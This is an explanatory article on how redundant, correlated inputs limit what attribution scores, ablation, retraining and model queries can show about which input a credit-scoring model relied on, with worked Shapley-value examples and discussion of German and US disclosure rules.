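# Redundant inputs and what attribution audits can show about which input a model relied on

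## Redundant inputs, attribution scores and audits

Redundant inputs are inputs to a model that carry the same information about its output. They complicate the common question of which input an automated decision relied on. For example, a lender's credit model might have inputs that include each applicant's postcode and income. The two are correlated in the lender's records because people on low incomes tend to live in the same districts. When the model rejects an applicant, someone may want to know whether it relied on the postcode or the income.

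Which input a model relied on can matter legally. Since 20 November 2026 Germany has had a new rule on credit scores, § 37a of its federal data protection act. The committee text of the rule, in the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), forbids using address data to produce such scores. The text does not forbid using income that an applicant declares. It also requires whoever produces the scores to tell people, on request, which criteria were used and how the most influential ones are weighted relative to each other. The rule applies directly only to automated decisions, according to the Datenschutzkonferenz's *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026), a resolution of the German data protection authorities. In the United States, a creditor that refuses credit must state its "principal reasons".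 The official interpretation requires these to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", according to Shanklin, Němeček and Biega's *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026).

A lender could delete the postcode field and still have a model that responds to where people live, because income may carry much of the same information. An input that carries information about another attribute, often a legally protected one, is called a proxy for that attribute.

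*Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) defines an audit as a "systematic, independent, and evidence-based evaluation", typically against a standard set in advance. Many published AI audits are less strict. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of AI system integration, found that most lacked an external, independent auditor and that their criteria varied considerably, so they looked more like evaluations. The difference hardly matters for redundant inputs, because a regulator's inspector and the lender's own analyst both have to describe what the model did using the model, some data and a set of scores.

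### Attribution, reliance and ablation

An attribution assigns each input a score for its contribution to an output. Vendors sell tools that compute these scores. Amazon's documentation for one such tool, *Feature Attributions that Use Shapley Values*, uses college admissions as an example and suggests that the scores could help determine whether an applicant's grade average or SAT result was "most responsible" for the model's predictions. Those two inputs tend to be correlated.

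Reliance is how a model's output depends on an input. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) uses the term "model reliance" for a property of a whole model. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) defines it as the change in the model's loss, roughly its average error, when a random draw replaces the input's real value. This test averages over many people, so it does not show whether the model relied on the input for one applicant. The simplest test for a single decision is to change one input, hold the others fixed and see whether the output changes.

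Auditors sometimes take a high attribution score as proof that a model relies on an input. *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* (2026) reports that high SHAP values for a borrower's credit limit "prove that the model relies heavily" on it. (SHAP is a widely used method for estimating Shapley values, which the next part defines.) That conclusion may well be right, but attribution and reliance are different quantities, and they can differ when inputs carry the same information.

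Ablation is closer to a direct test. The auditor removes, masks or replaces an input, or a component inside the model, and measures the change in output. Leave-one-out ablation removes one input and keeps all the others, while joint removal takes out every copy of a piece of information at once. The standard worry about leave-one-out is that if two features are highly correlated, dropping either one might barely change the prediction. AWS gives this as a reason to prefer Shapley values, which take every combination of inputs into account.

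### The Shapley value

Most models need a number for every input, so removing an input means choosing what to put in its place. The value function, $v(S)$, specifies this choice by defining the model's output when only the inputs in the set $S$ are known. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes three common versions.

- Fill the empty slots from one fixed reference case, the baseline.
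- Fill them with values drawn from a reference distribution, whatever the known inputs happen to be, and average the outputs.
- Average the model's output only over cases that match the known inputs.

The last two versions agree if the reference distribution is the data distribution and the inputs are statistically independent, but they generally differ when the inputs are dependent.

The choice of reference cases can also change attribution scores, even when the model stays the same. In a simulation of credit refusals, *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) compared refused applicants with approved ones from one band of scores. Choosing different approved applicants from the same band changed which group of inputs had the highest attribution score for 32 percent of the refused applicants.

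Once the value function is fixed, the Shapley value of input $i$ is its average marginal contribution over all the orders in which one could add the inputs. For a set $N$ of $d$ inputs,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket holds what $i$ adds when the inputs in $S$ are already there. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. Lloyd Shapley, who devised the formula in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game, proved that no other rule has all of these properties:

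- the scores add up to the whole difference between $v(N)$ and $v(\varnothing)$;
- two inputs that contribute equally to every set get equal scores;
- an input that never contributes anything gets zero;
- if one value function is the sum of two others, so are its scores.

With two inputs the formula shrinks to

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1\}) - v(\varnothing)\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\bigr].$$

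In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a record of delinquency raises an applicant's log-odds of default (the logarithm of the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment) by 3, and recent credit inquiries raise it by 2.5, each regardless of the other. Suppose the two are also independent in the population, so a lender can't use one to predict the other. The baseline is an applicant with neither mark, and $v$ measures the change in log-odds from that baseline. Then $v(\varnothing)=0$, delinquency alone gives 3, inquiries alone give 2.5 and both give 5.5. Delinquency adds 3 whether it comes first or second, so its Shapley value is 3. Similarly, the Shapley value of inquiries is 2.5.

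Averaging matters only when the order in which the inputs are added changes how much each one adds. If the model adds one more point when both marks are present, the total is 6.5. Delinquency then adds 3 if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, so its score is the average, 3.5. Inquiries add 2.5 if they come first and 3.5 if they come second, so their score is 3. The scores again sum to the total, and each includes half of the extra point.

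*Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) shows that when a linear model's inputs are independent, each input's score depends only on how far that input is from its own mean. When inputs are correlated, knowing one changes the expected values of the others, and this change affects the scores. Copies of an input therefore share credit in ways that depend on the value function.

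### Two kinds of redundancy, and irrelevance

Inputs are statistically redundant when they agree or correlate in the data, whatever the model does with them. If a loan amount appears once in euros and again in cents, the two columns are exact copies because they can never disagree. Postcode and income are noisy copies because they only usually agree.

A model trained on data can use one input in place of another when the two are noisy copies of each other. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) describes a test on artificial data with 1,000 strongly correlated features, only a few of which determined the outcome. The procedure collected the 1,000 best sparse models it could find. These models mostly used the true features, but feature 599 appeared in place of the neighbouring true feature, 600, and the two received similar importance scores.

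Functional redundancy is a property of a model that gives the same output if any one of several inputs is present. For example, either of two smoke detectors may be able to set off a building's fire alarm. The detectors may be in different rooms and rarely go off together, so functional redundancy does not require statistical redundancy. In Shanklin and colleagues' credit example, a penalty applies if either of two factors is adverse. When both are adverse, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so a score that measures each factor's individual effect attributes the penalty to neither. An output is overdetermined when two or more inputs were each sufficient to produce it.

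An input is irrelevant to a model, by contrast, if changing it never changes the output, whatever the other inputs are. The colour of an application's envelope is irrelevant to a model that doesn't use it. The cents column is likewise irrelevant to a model that computes only with the euros column, even though it is a perfect copy of the euros column in the data.

The literature does not use "redundant" consistently. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) calls an input redundant if it never changes the output. *MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) uses the word for a feature that adds nothing once all the others are known, which is much closer to the sense needed here. In its example, three variables form a chain, each after the first equal to the previous one plus noise, and the outcome is the third variable plus noise. The first variable contributes 1 unit of predictive value on its own and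 nothing once the third is known, but its Shapley value is still 1/3. Unlike an input that never changes the output, it would help predict the outcome if the other two variables were missing.

Copies also appear in the material that people give AI systems to read. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied questions about long documents. A typical question asks what share of voters saw more mudslinging than in past elections. The answer, 92 percent, appears in a chart and in the text on page 7, and again in a chart and a sentence on page 34, so a user who pastes the whole document into a prompt supplies the fact four times. Yuan and colleagues call a copy strict if it states the same value about the same thing ("fully 92%") and loose if it supports the same conclusion at a different precision or scope, as "about a third" does for 33 percent.

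In the main sample from one benchmark, 19.5 percent of the questions had at least one strict copy of a needed fact outside the place that the benchmark lists as its source. The rate was highest for financial reports, at 14 of 26 questions in a larger pool. A language model did the annotation, and two human reviewers who checked part of it found copies that it had missed. Correcting for those would raise the main sample's rate to between 30 and 33 percent, though the correction is based on very few questions.

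### Five models that agree on all the data

A small example shows most of the difficulties. A lender's model has two binary inputs, where $x_1 = 1$ if the applicant lives in a district with many defaults and $x_2 = 1$ if the applicant has a low income. The output is a risk score between 0 and 1, and the lender refuses anyone who scores 1. In the lender's data the two inputs are always equal, so every applicant is either (0,0) or (1,1).

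The model could compute any of five functions. It could return $x_1$ (the district) and ignore $x_2$ (income), or return $x_2$ and ignore $x_1$. It could also return the mean of the two, their logical OR, which is 1 if at least one input is 1, or their logical AND, which is 1 only if both are.

| Model | (0,0) | (1,1) | (1,0) | (0,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f = x_1$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $f = x_2$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
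| Mean | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AND | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If both inputs have the same value $t$, then $x_1$, $x_2$, their mean, their OR and their AND all equal $t$. So all five models give the same output for every applicant in the data, and no number of such records is enough to distinguish them. This is an extreme form of the Rashomon effect. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, describe the ordinary form, in which several models predict almost equally well while relying on different features.

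Statistical redundancy is the same for all five models because it is a property of the data. Only OR has functional redundancy. Income is irrelevant in the model that returns $x_1$, and the district is irrelevant in the model that returns $x_2$.

The decision to explain is the refusal of an applicant at (1,1), and the baseline is (0,0), an applicant whom the lender would not refuse. With that baseline, $v(\varnothing)$ is 0 and $v(\{1,2\})$ is 1 for every model, so the models differ only in $v(\{1\}) = f(1,0)$ and $v(\{2\}) = f(0,1)$, the last two columns of the table. The lender has never seen an applicant at either point. As Sarpong and Commey note, when two inputs are always equal, (1,0) and (0,1) fall outside the data, yet ablation and baseline Shapley values both need the model's output there.

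### What an auditor may want to claim

Shanklin and colleagues observe that one can read the same attribution as a forecast of how the output will change, as a ranking, or as a selection of the inputs that count. A selection can mean that the output depends on those inputs or that they are enough to support it. An auditor might want to write any of the following about the applicant at (1,1).

- Income was necessary. Had income been at its baseline value and everything else as it was, the output would have been different. With text, the claim can concern one passage or the fact it states, and Yuan and colleagues keep these apart: one can ask whether the answer changes without the chart on page 7, or whether it changes without the 92 percent anywhere in the document.
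- Income was sufficient. With income at its actual value and everything else at baseline, the output would have been the same.
- The model read income. The value in that slot entered the computation that produced this output. This is a claim about what happened inside the model, where necessity and sufficiency are claims about what it would have returned in other cases.
- Income mattered more than postcode. Amazon's question about grades and SAT results has this form, and so does the German duty to disclose how the most influential criteria weigh against each other.
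- Postcode was not used. This could mean that the model has no postcode field, that changing the postcode never changes the output, that it made no difference for this applicant, or that no information about where the applicant lives reached the model by any route, declared income included.

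## What data, retraining and model queries can identify

An auditor can support a claim about which input a model relied on only when the evidence rules out the alternatives. A quantity is identifiable from some kind of evidence if any two situations that differ in the quantity would also differ in the evidence. If two models depend on different inputs but would produce the same records, an auditor cannot determine from those records which model the lender runs.

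Some auditors see only a log of past applicants and their scores. Others can also submit invented applicants to the deployed model, and a few have the training data and code, so they can train new models. Retraining takes the most work, but two well-chosen queries can reveal more about the deployed model than training a thousand new ones.

### Logged decisions

The lender's log covers only applicants at (0,0) and (1,1), where the five example models agree, so the log cannot identify which input a model relied on. A model that ignores income and one that uses it both fit every record.

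*Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (Lei You, 2026) proves a result of the same form about redundant models. A target model is redundant if a weighted mix of the other models in its collection can do everything it does. The proof compares two collections whose logs cover only some of the possible inputs. In both collections, every model returns 0 on the logged inputs. On the remaining inputs, the other models still return 0, but the target returns 0 in the first collection and 1 in the second. The logs are identical however long they are, even though the target is replaceable only in the first collection. The same reasoning applies to redundant inputs, because the five credit models differ only on inputs missing from the log.

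When one input is a noisy copy of the other, the log contains a few records where the two differ, and these can help identify the model. Suppose an applicant with a good income lives in a high-default district, which puts them at (1,0), and scored 1. Only $x_1$ and OR give that score, so this one record eliminates three of the five models. Real data are rarely this clear, because such records are scarce when the copies are close. An unusual applicant also tends to differ from the others in age, debts and much else, so the auditor can't simply attribute the score to the district.

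### Queries to one fixed model

An auditor who can query the model can submit (1,0) and (0,1) instead of waiting for an exception. The two outputs distinguish all five models and establish what the refusal at (1,1) depended on, relative to the baseline (0,0).

| Score at (1,0) | Score at (0,1) | Model | The refusal at (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $f = x_1$ | The district was necessary and sufficient |
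| 0 | 1 | $f = x_2$ | Income was necessary and sufficient |
| ½ | ½ | Mean | Both were necessary, each adding half the score |
| 0 | 0 | AND | Both were necessary |
| 1 | 1 | OR | Either was sufficient, neither was necessary |

Two binary inputs have only four combinations. The log gives the output for two of them and the queries give the other two, so the auditor now knows the entire function.

An auditor who sees only "approve" or "refuse" cannot distinguish the mean from AND, because the lender refuses only applicants who score 1 and both models give that score only at (1,1). The claim that both inputs were necessary for the refusal still holds, but an auditor who has to report how the score weights the inputs would need the scores themselves.

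If both queries return 1, the model is OR, and the auditor knows the whole function. The question "was it the district or the income?" still has no single answer, because either one would have led to the refusal without the other. When the auditor had only the log, the model's reliance was unknown, and the question might have had a definite answer that a test could find. Now the auditor knows that the output is overdetermined, and further queries would only confirm this.

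The two situations call for different reports. Reporting that the records do not show which input the model used describes a gap in the evidence, while reporting that either input alone was enough is a complete finding about the model and this applicant. If either input was enough but the lender's letter names only low income, the applicant may find a better-paid job, apply again from the same address and be refused again. An auditor who has only the log can't choose between the two reports, because OR is one of the five models that fit the log.

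Overdetermination is a property of an output, not of a whole model. The same OR model refuses an applicant at (1,0) because of the district alone. Overdetermination also concerns necessity and sufficiency, so it leaves open which value the computation read. A program that checks the district first and stops if it finds a 1 doesn't read the income in that case, but queries can't reveal this because its answers are the same as those of OR.

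Querying every combination of inputs soon becomes impractical, because each additional binary input doubles the number of combinations. Twenty binary inputs have more than a million. Assumptions about the model can reduce the number of queries needed. Lei You shows that if a model's response is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, $d$ suitably chosen queries recover all the weights exactly, provided the answers contain no noise. But the auditor has to know which features to include. For example, a weighted sum of district and income can represent the mean but not OR, which also needs their product as a feature.

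### Retraining and the Rashomon set

Retraining answers a question about the data: which models could the lender have ended up with? Aaron Fisher, Cynthia Rudin and Francesca Dominici made this question precise in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*. They start from a reference model $f_{\text{ref}}$, which might be a rule already in use, such as a flowchart for predicting injury severity in an emergency room. The Rashomon set contains every model in a class $\mathcal{F}$ whose expected loss is at most $\epsilon$ higher:

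$$\mathcal{R}(\epsilon) = \{f \in \mathcal{F} : \mathbb{E}\,L(f,Z) \le \mathbb{E}\,L(f_{\text{ref}},Z) + \epsilon\}.$$

Here $Z$ is a random case, consisting of inputs and an outcome. Analysts who clean the data differently or choose different variables could arrive at different models in this set. Model class reliance is the range of reliance on an input across these good models, from lowest to highest.

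Suppose half the applicants are at (0,0) and all repay, half are at (1,1) and all default, and the loss is squared error. All five credit models then have zero loss. Replacing the district with a random draw makes the model $x_1$ wrong half the time and raises its loss to ½, so its reliance on the district is ½ and its reliance on income is 0. For $x_2$ the figures are reversed. The mean has a reliance of ⅛ on each input, and OR and AND both have ¼ on each. Across the five models, model class reliance therefore runs from 0 to ½ for each input.

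If the range of reliance on an input stays well above zero, every good model in the class relies on that input. An auditor would then know, without querying the deployed model, that it relies on the input too, provided it belongs to this set of good models. When the input has a redundant copy, the lower end of the range falls to zero, because some good model can use the copy instead.

Separate ranges also hide the trade-off between copies. Both ranges here include 0, but no accurate model ignores both inputs. *Variable Importance Clouds* captures this trade-off by recording each model's reliance on all inputs as a single vector. However, different models can have the same vector. OR and AND both have (¼, ¼), although either input is enough for a refusal under OR and both are needed under AND. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) also points out that existing importance measures computed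 over a Rashomon set are unstable.

### Why no ranking can satisfy every retrained model

People who use attribution scores often want a ranking. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that correlated inputs put a limit on what a ranking can do. Their theorem is about global attributions, which give each input one score for a whole model, such as its average absolute SHAP value. Write $\varphi_j(f)$ for the score of input $j$ in model $f$. They define three properties of a ranking:

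- It is faithful to a model if it places $j$ above $k$ whenever $\varphi_j(f) > \varphi_k(f)$.
- It is stable if it is the same ranking for every model in the class.
- It is complete if it puts one input above the other in every pair, with no ties.

The theorem assumes a condition called the Rashomon property, which holds when, for any two inputs $j$ and $k$ in a correlated group, some model in the class scores $j$ higher and another scores $k$ higher. Under that assumption, no ranking has all three properties.

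The proof uses a model $f$ that scores $j$ above $k$ and a model $f'$ that scores $k$ above $j$, such as the models $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the credit example. A complete ranking must put either $j$ or $k$ on top for each model, and a stable ranking must put the same one on top for both. The ranking is therefore unfaithful to $f'$ if it puts $j$ on top and to $f$ if it puts $k$ on top.

Correlation between inputs matters because it helps to produce models that disagree, although the proof does not use it. Caraker and colleagues show this for interchangeable inputs, meaning that swapping them leaves the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes unchanged. If two such inputs have different scores in a model, swapping the columns it reads gives a new model with the same expected loss and the two scores exchanged. The Rashomon property therefore holds as long as the model class allows the swap.

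For two highly correlated inputs to change order between training runs, they must also have similar importance. In data on 32,581 loans from the American company Lending Club, a borrower's age and length of credit history correlate at 0.86, but age contributed about three times as much to the models. No correlated pair in that data changed order between training runs. It is less clear how large the difference in importance must be to keep the order stable. At a correlation of 0.9 and a gap of 0.2 between the two inputs' true coefficients, the order flips 48 percent of the time in one of the paper's simulations and never flips in another.

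For noisy copies, more data can narrow the set of good models, at a price. In a linear model with noise variance $\sigma^2$, $n$ records and two standardised inputs with correlation $\rho$, the variance of any unbiased estimate of the difference between their coefficients is at least

$$\frac{2\sigma^2}{n(1-\rho)}.$$

At a correlation of 0.98, the lender needs fifty times as many records to estimate the difference as well as it could with uncorrelated inputs. At a correlation of 1, no number of records is enough. These limits apply to estimating the relationship in the population, and the auditor cannot learn from them which coefficients the lender's existing model has.

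### How far one model can favour one copy

Gradient boosting, a common method for credit models, builds decision trees one after another, each fitting the errors that the earlier trees left. Caraker and colleagues argue that this gives an advantage to whichever copy the first tree happens to split on. Once the model has used that copy, only a fraction $1-\rho^2$ of the other one's variance is new information. They assume that over $T$ trees the first copy gets $T/(2-\rho^2)$ splits and the other gets $(1-\rho^2)T/(2-\rho^2)$. If an input's attribution is also proportional to its number of splits, dividing one by the other gives

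$$\frac{\varphi_{\text{first}}}{\varphi_{\text{other}}} = \frac{1}{1-\rho^2}.$$

The formula also assumes that each split captures all the available signal in the input, but splits in real trees don't. The paper's measured split counts show how much this matters.

| Ratio of splits | $\rho = 0.3$ | $\rho = 0.7$ | $\rho = 0.9$ | $\rho = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 1.10 | 1.96 | 5.26 | 10.26 |
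| Trees of depth 1 | 1.28 | 1.42 | 1.99 | 2.16 |
| Trees of depth 3 | 1.19 | 1.24 | 1.30 | 1.32 |
| Trees of depth 6 | 1.65 | 1.74 | 1.90 | 2.03 |

At high correlations, the formula gives values two to eight times too large. A corrected version, $1/(1-\alpha\rho^2)$ with $\alpha$ around 0.6, fits trees of depth 1 well. The correction has a rationale, because the best single split of a normally distributed input captures $2/\pi$, about 64 percent, of its variance. For deeper trees the ratio barely depends on the correlation, so neither version describes them. Caraker and colleagues call the formula an order-of-magnitude prediction.

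The ratio is different for other methods. Lasso, a form of linear regression that drops inputs by setting their coefficients to zero, keeps one copy and discards the rest in their analysis, so the ratio is infinite. In a random forest, which trains its trees independently, the ratio approaches 1 as the number of trees grows. The ranking is still unreliable, because a complete ranking has to place one copy above the others however small the gap is, and a tiny gap can easily change sign in the next training run.

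### How often rankings change in practice

Caraker and colleagues measured how common the problem is by training 20 gradient-boosted models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random seed. They called a dataset unstable if, for at least one pair of inputs with a correlation above 0.5, more than 10 percent of the models ranked the two in a different order from the majority. By that standard, 52 datasets (68 percent) were unstable. The share was 35 percent for datasets with fewer than 20 inputs and 93 percent for the rest.

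They describe 68 percent as a conservative figure, because 20 models are too few to detect every unstable pair. A pair whose true rate of disagreement is exactly 10 percent would cross the threshold only about a third of the time. But the "at least one pair" rule tends to raise the figure. By their own calculation, a pair with a true rate of 5 percent would cross the threshold 7.5 percent of the time. If thirty such pairs were independent, the chance that at least one would cross it is about 90 percent. This may explain some of the jump between small and large datasets. So the survey is good evidence that reordering is common somewhere in a ranking, but weaker evidence about any particular pair.

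In one extreme case, from a standard breast-cancer dataset, two measures of the size of cell nuclei, perimeter and area, correlate at 0.98, and their order in the ranking flipped in 48 percent of comparisons between models. Part of the instability in that dataset arose because each seed also had its own test cases. Fixing the test cases reduced the number of unstable pairs of inputs from 162 to 102 out of 435. When the researchers switched off the random sampling of rows and columns during training, all 50 seeds produced the same ranking. The order can flip only if there is some source of randomness, which can be sampling during training or new training data.

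### What the computer-checked proof covers

Caraker and colleagues checked their theorems in Lean, a program that verifies each step of a formal proof. The central theorem needs no added axioms. Its only hypothesis is the Rashomon property, which means that two models in the class rank a pair of inputs in opposite ways.

The quantitative results depend on more axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. The ratio $1/(1-\rho^2)$ depends on nine, including the formulas for the number of splits, and the convergence result for the remedy below uses all sixteen. Lean confirms that the ratio follows from the split counts, but it can't confirm that real boosted trees have those split counts, and the measurements above suggest that they often don't. The paper acknowledges that it argues only informally that two inputs almost never get exactly equal scores, which is a step in its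 argument that ordinary training always has the Rashomon property.

Through the exercise, the team found that two of the original axioms led to contradictions, so they restricted those two to ensembles in which each copy comes first equally often. They then constructed an example that satisfies all the axioms about models and attributions, which shows that those axioms no longer contradict each other.

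### Averaging over models

Since no ranking can have all three properties, Caraker and colleagues suggest giving up completeness. Their method, DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP), trains $M$ models with different seeds and averages each input's importance:

$$\bar\varphi_j = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\varphi_j(f_i).$$

Interchangeable inputs have the same expected score, so their average scores converge as more models are included, and the method treats them as tied. In a finite ensemble the averages are rarely exactly equal, so the analyst needs a rule for calling ties. The paper divides the average difference between two inputs by its standard error and treats the pair as unresolved if the result is below 1.96. Averaging over the ensemble does not change the deployed model.

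Averaging 25 models cut the flip rate within correlated groups from 16–19 percent to below 4 percent on simulated data with correlations between 0.5 and 0.9. Nearly identical inputs in real data can require far more models. For the perimeter and area of cell nuclei, the flip rate was still 45 percent with ten models and 30 percent with 25. It was zero with 50, but the pool held only 50 models, so every ensemble of that size was the same. The paper's formula gives about 120 models as the number needed for this pair.

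### When the audit concerns one deployed model

One objection to this is that most audits concern a particular model. An applicant wants to know why the lender's model rejected her, not what a model trained with a different seed might have predicted. A ranking of inputs for one fixed model can be faithful and complete even if it doesn't hold for models the lender never used.

Averaging reliance over retrained models can give the wrong answer about the deployed one. Suppose the lender deploys $x_1$, which uses only the district, and an auditor's retraining produces $x_1$ half the time and $x_2$ the other half. The average reliance is ¼ on each input, so the auditor reports a tie. That report understates the deployed model's use of the district, which matters under the German ban on address data. If the lender had deployed $x_2$, the same report would wrongly implicate a model that ignores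 the district. The averaged scores also match those of OR and AND, though neither model is in the ensemble.

Caraker and colleagues concede much of this. They write that the impossibility result "characterizes the Rashomon set, not a single deployed model", and for debugging a deployed model they recommend reporting its own SHAP values with a warning about instability. Their experiments support the distinction. When they kept one neural network fixed and repeatedly estimated its SHAP values with different random samples of 50 reference cases, 11 percent of input pairs were unstable, compared with 87 percent across 20 retrained networks. Most of the instability therefore comes from changing the model, and an auditor of a fixed model can reduce the rest by using more reference cases.

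They also list auditing among the occasions when instability arises, which is right if the auditor retrains the model or compares successive versions. Their corollary that single-model audits for proxies are coin flips is also about repeated training, so it doesn't imply that the result is random when an auditor tests one already trained model.

Stability matters when the claim is about the lender's procedure. In a simulation with 10,000 loan applications and five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus, Caraker and colleagues trained 25 models and compared the top reason each gave for a refusal. For 43 percent of the 6,602 refused applicants, the reason depended on the model. A lender that retrains every month could therefore give the same person different reasons in March and April for an unchanged application. An ensemble would show that the data and training method do not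 determine the top reason, which the lender should know before it bases a policy on one ranking. The auditor would still have to query the deployed model to find out what it does.

Deleting a column and retraining has the same limitation. If a model trained without the district is just as accurate, the district was redundant in the data, but the original model may still have relied on it completely.

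### What attribution scores alone can identify

An auditor with a fixed model might compute only its attribution scores. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines what an auditor can learn from such scores about how a model responds near a particular case, such as whether a small rise in an applicant's income would raise or lower the applicant's score. The paper's results hold even when no inputs are redundant.

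The theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. "Complete" here means that the scores add up, as Shapley values do, to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline, not that the scores are free of ties. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up a model's slopes along a path from the baseline to the case, satisfy both. Caraker and colleagues mistakenly summarise the result as saying that completeness and linearity "cannot coexist". Both methods have both properties, and the theorem is about what methods with these properties can fail to show.

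A model with one input is enough to see the problem. Completeness then fixes the score as

$$\phi = f(x) - \mathbb{E}\,f(X),$$

where $X$ is a random draw from the baseline. Suppose one model is flat around the applicant's income $x$ and another rises steeply through it, and both return 0 at $x$ itself. Each score is then minus the model's average output over the baseline. By raising or lowering the outputs far away from $x$, one can give both models a score of 0, or both a score of 1, without touching what they do near the applicant. A score of 0 therefore doesn't show that the model is insensitive to income, and a score of 1 doesn't show that it is sensitive.

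Bilodeau and colleagues extend this construction to many inputs under two assumptions. The first is that the input varies continuously around the case and some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood of interest. The second is that the class of models can combine any local behaviour under consideration with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere, as neural networks of reasonable size can. Then for every such local behaviour and every possible score, some model has both.

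The consequence concerns any rule that looks only at the attribution and decides between two local behaviours, such as "flat" and "rising". Its specificity is the chance that it says "flat" when the model is flat, and its sensitivity is the chance that it says "rising" when the model is rising, each taken for the least favourable model. The theorem is that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

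A fair coin toss already reaches this limit. The proof is an identifiability argument like the one for the lender's log. It uses two models with different local behaviour and the same score, so a rule based only on the score cannot distinguish them.

Two results from Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that attribution failures are not limited to worst-case models that training might never produce. They prove that for simple one-input curves of the form $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn at random, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the direction of the slope between 25 and 50 percent of the time for a range of baselines. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and compared attributions with the effect of varying one input by up to 10 percent of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the tests. Simple gradients sometimes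 did much better on tabular data, but every method was near chance on images.

These tests were about how a model behaves near a given case, but SHAP compares the case with a baseline that may be far away. Its scores can therefore be correct Shapley values and still be poor guides to local behaviour. The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, where all the usual methods recover the behaviour exactly, or to the two binary inputs of the credit example, which can't vary by small amounts.

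Repeated queries escape the theorem because they give the auditor something that the attribution leaves out. The flat model and the rising model have the same score, but their outputs differ at a slightly higher income, and an auditor can simply ask for that output. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a guarantee for models whose output can't change by more than $L$ times the change in the input. Such a model can't hide a sizeable response in an arbitrarily narrow spike, so randomly chosen points will eventually hit it. For detecting a response of size $\varepsilon$ to changes of up to $\delta$ in one input, $n$ queries give a specificity of 1 and a sensitivity of

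$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

With $L = 1$, a 5 percent change in the input and a response of 1 percent, each query has a 40 percent chance of detecting the response, so five queries detect it 92 percent of the time. The number of queries needed grows exponentially when several inputs vary together. For ten inputs, such as ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, the paper estimates that a sensitivity above 90 percent requires roughly 20,000 queries. The same limit on how fast the output can change doesn't make attribution scores reliable, because the problematic pairs of models exist under that limit too.

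The guarantee also depends on knowing $L$. Boosted trees, which many lenders use, have outputs that jump, so no finite $L$ applies to them. If an auditor queries such a model a thousand times and finds no response to income, they have good evidence about the points tested, but a jump could still lie between them. Someone with access to the trees can see where the jumps are and query on either side of each one.

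## How the Shapley value divides credit between copies

To compute Shapley values for the refused applicant at (1,1), an auditor has to run the model at (1,0) and (0,1). Those are the two queries that distinguish all five credit models, but the averaging in the formula then discards part of what they revealed. With 0 in place of any absent input, $v(\varnothing)=0$ and $v(\{1,2\})=1$ for every model, so the two-input formula simplifies to

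$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\bigl[f(1,0)-f(0,1)\bigr], \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12 - \tfrac12\bigl[f(1,0)-f(0,1)\bigr].$$

| Model | $f(1,0)$ | $f(0,1)$ | District's score | Income's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f = x_1$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $f = x_2$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Mean | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| OR | 1 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| AND | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ |

Only the difference between the two outputs matters, and it is zero for the mean, OR and AND. Under OR, the district adds 1 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second. The reverse holds under AND, and under the mean it adds ½ either way. Its average contribution over the two orders is ½ in all three cases.

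The applicant therefore can't tell from a Shapley value of ½ for income whether a better-paid job would help. It would lower her risk score to 0 under AND and to ½ under the mean, so the lender would accept her in both cases. Under OR, her risk score would stay at 1. Shapley values of 1 for the district and 0 for income are more informative. Since the model's output always lies between 0 and 1, they can arise only if $f(1,0)=1$ and $f(0,1)=0$, which means that the district was both necessary and sufficient. The next section describes an interaction index, which recovers some of the information lost by averaging.

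The Shapley value splits credit evenly because it averages each input's contribution over all the orders in which the inputs can be added. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019), by Mukund Sundararajan and Amir Najmi, considers a model that computes the AND of three binary inputs by multiplying them. When all three are 1, each gets a third of the credit. If the inputs were added in a single fixed order instead, the last one would get all the credit. If the model computed OR, the first one would get it all.

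### More copies, smaller scores

Suppose a model takes the OR of $k$ copies of an input. In any order, the first copy moves the output from 0 to 1, and the others add nothing. Each copy comes first in $1/k$ of the orders, so its Shapley value is $1/k$.

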